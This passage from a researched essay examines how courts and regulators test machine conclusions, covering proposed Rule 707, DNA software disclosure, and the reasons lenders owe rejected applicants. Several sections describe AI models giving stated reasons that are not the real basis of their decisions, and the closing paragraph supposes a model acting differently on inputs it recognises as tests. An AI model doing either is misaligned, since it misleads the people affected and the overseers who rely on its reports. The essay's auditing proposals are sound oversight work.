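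On balance, the research supports letting examiners report identifications along with the results of relevant tests, but not letting them state without qualification that a particular gun fired a particular bullet. When no test resembles the case, as with a badly crushed fragment, the examiner should claim less.

White-box research could make these arguments more precise, but *Fell* is the only ruling described here that relied on it. Fader noted that nobody could explain why the FBI/Ames examiners changed their answers, because the researchers had recorded only conclusions. If firearms examiners marked the features they relied on, as fingerprint examiners did in the 2014 study, a court could at least see whether they disagree about the marks themselves or about how much agreement between marks to require.

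### Applying the courts' questions to AI

A buyer or regulator can ask the same questions about an AI system without waiting for a court, whether or not the proposed Rule 707 applies Rule 702's test to machine output.

An error rate should come with the conditions of the test. Suppose a company advertises that its triage model misses 1% of emergencies, a rate it measured on typed notes about adults. A hospital that wants to use the model for phone calls about children has the same problem as the Maryland court, which had results for Berettas and Rugers but a case about a Taurus. The hospital should also ask whether the 1% is a share of emergencies or of all calls. If emergencies are a small share of calls, a model that misses an emergency in 1% of all calls misses much more than 1% of emergencies.

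Other people should be able to apply a stated criterion. If a lending model declines applicants for "insufficient income stability", the bank can give that rule to two employees and have them sort 200 applications without seeing the model's decisions. If the two often disagree, the rule is no more of a standard than "sufficient agreement". If they agree with each other but not with the model, the rule is clear but the model doesn't follow it.

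A model that fails this test may still be worth using. Good results on realistic cases can justify relying on its decisions even if nobody can write down how it makes them, but they can't justify telling a rejected applicant that the model's stated reason is the real one. The Oregon court treated the lack of a usable criterion as sufficient reason to reject the identification itself. Someone choosing an AI system can instead judge the model's decisions separately from its stated reasons.

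The bank should also claim no more than the study supports. If the model's stated reason matched its measured behaviour in 76% of test cases, the bank can publish that figure along with the kind of loan it tested. It shouldn't tell an applicant, without qualification, that debt was the reason for the decision. Nor should it say only that the decision was "consistent with" its lending policy, since a vague enough policy is also consistent with approving the same applicant.

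## Legal rules for machine conclusions and their stated reasons

At Kobina Abruquah's trial, the defence could at least ask the firearms examiner how few matching features he would accept. If a program had compared the bullets and a police officer had read out its result, the defence would have had nobody to ask. Rule 702, the federal test for expert evidence, would not apply to the officer's testimony because the officer isn't an expert witness.

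### A conclusion with nobody to question

In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

When a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert, the main obstacle is usually authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party claims it is. The party needs only enough evidence that a jury could accept the claim, whereas Rule 702 requires the judge to find that an expert's method is more likely than not reliable.

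A memo by Daniel Capra, reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes how little testing a court may accept. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had put an Apple AirTag in an envelope and tracked her missing mail to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once, successfully, on a letter to her brother, and an appeals court accepted that. By the 5% standard used for records with no failures, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

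The AirTag probably deserved the court's trust for other reasons. But a party could try to offer a face-recognition match in the same way, through an officer who only ran the software. Capra's memo also describes a man who sued the St Louis police after officers with no training in the software arrested him, largely because of a false match.

### What Rule 707 would require

The committee published its first draft of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft from May 2026, which covers only the products of artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to establish that it:

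- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

These are Rule 702's requirements without the reference to an expert. Under the revision, a party would still ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Judges could accept other proof only in "exceptional circumstances". The party would also have to give the other side advance notice.

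### Supporters and critics

Of the 59 comments on the first draft, 27 opposed it, 27 supported it with changes, and 3 supported it as written. The most common complaint was that the rule would let parties use AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested the rule, replied, "On the contrary, the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). Few requirements now apply to such evidence, and the rule would add one.

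The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the first draft covered too much. Its members routinely use surveillance video, location data and electronic health records without an expert. Capra replied that the rule wouldn't apply to a camera recording because a recording isn't an opinion. The association doubted that every judge would read the rule that way, and the committee largely conceded the point by changing the wording to "artificial intelligence".

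According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. Two cases in Capra's memo show that they do when an expert testifies, but this doesn't address Roth's point about cases where no expert testifies.

The Department of Justice argued that the rule was premature because only a handful of cases had arisen. It also warned that hearings would examine the tool and not just one opinion, so parties might litigate a case to influence later ones. AI raises a further problem, because courts could keep relying on a ruling that a program is reliable after the version the judge examined has been replaced.

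### Delay, and a conference in Boston

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and kept the revised draft for further study. The text had changed so much that the committee would have to publish it for comment again, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* puts the earliest date the rule could take effect at December 2029.

The committee also planned an October conference with outside experts. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, its purpose was to ask whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes were needed at all. (LCJ, or Lawyers for Civil Justice, is a coalition of law firms and corporations.)

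Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting took place in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she didn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. Rule 707 addresses a different problem, since it concerns output that everyone agrees came from AI, while the AI origin of a deepfake is hidden.

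Rule 707 looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and he would extend it to AI output, with exceptions for output that deserves admission. According to Furman's report, the existing hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is true if cross-examination means asking the system for its reasons, since the answer would be another self-report. But a lawyer with access to the system could change one fact and run it again, which no lawyer can do with a human witness's memory.

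### When the system explains itself

Suppose a prosecutor offers a match from a face-recognition system that gives a reason, such as a scar on the left cheek. The reason alone wouldn't satisfy the draft rule. The prosecutor would need to show that the training photographs included enough people like the defendant, and that someone had tested the system on images as blurred as the one in the case. She should also be able to identify the system's version and settings, and show that running the same image again gives the same result.

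*Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case discussed in Capra's memo, shows how little a system's assessment of its own reliability adds to the evidence. An expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt into Copilot. When the court asked whether the calculations were reliable enough for court, the output recommended that experts verify them. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

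The varying figures were good evidence against the calculation, but the cautious self-assessment was not, because a model trained to sound more confident could have produced the same varying figures with a "yes".

Law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose article the memo excerpts, say that before a court could use an explanation, it must reasonably represent what the system did, make sense to the person who receives it, and contain enough detail to justify the output. A reader can judge from the explanation whether it makes sense and is detailed, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it represents what the system did.

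For the face-recognition system, a tester could cover the scar in a set of test photographs and compare the results with a plain repeat. If the system still returns the same matches just as confidently, the scar probably wasn't what mattered. (It could be one of several features, each enough for a match, so the tester should also try covering other features together with the scar.)

A faithful explanation can still come with a wrong conclusion. A system that cites a scar may really have relied on it, but matched the wrong person because they had a scar too. An unfaithful explanation could also help to show that a conclusion is right. In a test on 1,000 matches with known answers, for example, 98% might be right when a person can see the feature the system cites, and 80% when nobody can. A visible scar would then be a reason to trust the match more, even if the system never used it.

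So a system's explanation can count as evidence of reliability only after someone has measured how explanations of that kind relate to correct answers. Some commenters on Rule 707 suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make a strict requirement for an expert outdated. A court could use such a system if the term means that it tests itself on cases with known answers, chosen by outsiders, and publishes the results. If the term means only that the system states that its own answer is correct, it has the same weakness as the examiner who defined sufficient agreement as whatever convinced her.

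### Is tested accuracy enough?

According to the first draft's explanatory note, judges should usually exclude output from systems that nobody can explain, but the party offering it could overcome the problem by showing how the developer trained the system and by producing validation studies with a low error rate.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in another article that Capra excerpts, also accept testing as a substitute for explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Would you rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has safely completed 100 flights but has no explanation?

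Most people would rightly choose the second aircraft. But 100 flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%, which airline passengers would not accept. We trust real aircraft because they have made millions of flights and because engineers understand why they stay up. Feigenson and Carney concede that developers rarely let independent researchers test AI programs used in the justice system, and that the few results are mixed, so a court will often have neither a good explanation nor a good test.

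Jurs and DeVito would exclude the output of neural networks because a judge can't trace how the network reached its result. They describe an image system that learned to recognise horses from a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. It would have done very well on any test with pictures from the same source. Their example is a good argument for testing on pictures from other sources, but it doesn't show that testing can't work, because the fault becomes obvious once the pictures have no tag or the tag appears on pictures of cows.

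Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke University, argue that "glass box" models, which people can read and check, are often at least as accurate as black boxes, and that the government should have to justify using a black box in a criminal case. A glass box might be a short table that adds points for a few facts about a person. If the defendant gets three points for someone else's conviction, his lawyer can find the mistake in the table. A validation study would not reveal it, because it measures how often the system is right about other people.

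Their claim about accuracy is most convincing for information that fits in a table, such as a criminal record, and harder to generalise to photographs or free text. The argument about individual mistakes doesn't depend on that claim, because even if a black box made slightly fewer errors overall, defendants would have more trouble finding the ones it did make.

A language model that explains itself isn't a glass box in this sense. Rudin has long argued against attaching explanations to black-box models, because an explanation that matched everything the model computed would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. A lender or prosecutor who offers a fluent explanation instead of a readable rule has not met Garrett and Rudin's demand.

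Rules that people can read also need testing. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, another case in Capra's memo, a damages expert used two patent-scoring tools, one he couldn't explain and one whose scoring he understood. The court rejected his use of both. With the second tool, he had weighted every input equally without any reason, and some inputs, such as the number of inventors, had no clear connection to a patent's value.

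Large tests on similar cases can show that a conclusion is probably right, but they can't rule out a mistake in one defendant's case.

### Opening up DNA software

Defendants have fought hardest for access to programs that analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. Such a program calculates how many times more probable the mixture is if the defendant contributed to it than if an unknown person did. Fingerprint examiners are supposed to weigh the same kind of ratio in their heads, but the program produces a number.

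New York City's medical examiner wrote a program of this kind, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and its laboratory used it in many criminal cases. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the program's source code to the defence. A protective order at first kept the code from the public. Caproni now sits on the committee that drafted Rule 707.

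The defence's software expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation, which the laboratory hadn't disclosed to defendants. The laboratory stood by its results. Dropping the data could help or harm a defendant, depending on the sample. But the program's actual procedure differed from the one lawyers and judges had been arguing about, and nobody outside the laboratory could have learned this from the program's reports.

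In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted similar access to TrueAllele, a commercial program. The defence could see the source code under a protective order, along with records of testing, reported bugs and changes to the software. The court wanted the defence to have this material before the hearing on the program's reliability, so that it could affect the decision.

Access to the source code would help the defence much less with a language model. Programmers wrote the rule that dropped the DNA data, so another programmer could find it, but nobody can read a language model's criteria from its code. The defence would get more from being allowed to run altered inputs through the exact version used in the case, as many times as it liked.

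Roth asked the committee to use its note to tell judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the parties could obtain research licences. A licence is much less useful if the developer has already retired the version that produced the evidence, so courts would also need developers to keep old versions.

### Reasons owed to a rejected applicant

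Outside the courtroom, some laws require organisations to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit inadequate.

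The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

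American lenders have a narrower, much older duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but this didn't change the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

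Even with a simple points system, the "principal" reason depends on the comparison. The official commentary allows a lender to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
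|---|---|---|---|
| Level of debt | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 22 |

Compared with all applicants, a rejected credit applicant is 10 points short on debt and 5 short on credit history, so the reason for her rejection is debt. The reason changes to credit history if she is compared with those who just passed, because she is 4 points short of them on debt and 12 short on credit history. Both reasons describe the system truthfully, but they would lead her to make different changes before applying again.

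### A specific reason that isn't the real one

A lender that uses a language model has no points to compare, as it would with a points system. If it copies the model's explanation into the refusal letter, the letter might cite "debt payments at 46% of income". That reason is specific, easy to read and true of the applicant, but the model could still have refused her because of her postcode.

Both laws forbid this, since the European court required disclosure of the principles actually applied and the American commentary requires disclosure of the factors actually considered. But neither an applicant nor a regulator can tell from the letters whether a lender has complied, no matter how many they read. Laws that require clear reasons may make the problem harder to notice, because lenders will choose models that write clear reasons.

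Experiments that change one input are the best check on a stated reason. Suppose a regulator takes 200 refusals that cite debt, changes only the debt in each to a level the lender normally accepts, and reruns the applications. If 60 become approvals, and rerunning the originals unchanged turns 10 into approvals, the effect of debt is 30% − 5%, or 25 percentage points. If changing only the postcode turns 110 into approvals, its effect is 50 points. Debt mattered in some of these decisions, but postcode, which the letters left out, mattered in more of them.

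If the model still refuses an applicant after the regulator lowers the debt in her application, that doesn't prove the letter was false. An applicant with heavy debts and a very short employment history might fail on either ground alone. The regulator should therefore also correct all the problems listed in the letter at once. If the model still refuses her, either it used something the letter doesn't mention or the corrections were too small.

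The same check works on the kind of explanation the European court suggested. If a company tells a customer that she would have passed with €300 more monthly income, anyone with access to the system can test that claim in seconds. But the claim can be true and still unhelpful, because she might also have passed with a different postcode and no extra income, and the company has no obvious incentive to tell her that.

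Regulators could also check the reasons in refusal letters with the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used on AI explanations. Unlike changing one input, this test would catch reasons that are too vague to be useful. The measure of grounding that Atkinson and colleagues tried isn't ready for this use.

An applicant can't run these tests herself. She has only one application and no access to the model, and she can't lawfully understate her debt to see what happens. The lender can run the tests before it sends the letters, and a regulator or court can require the results. Some of the test applications should go into the ordinary queue, in case the model responds differently to applications it can identify as tests.
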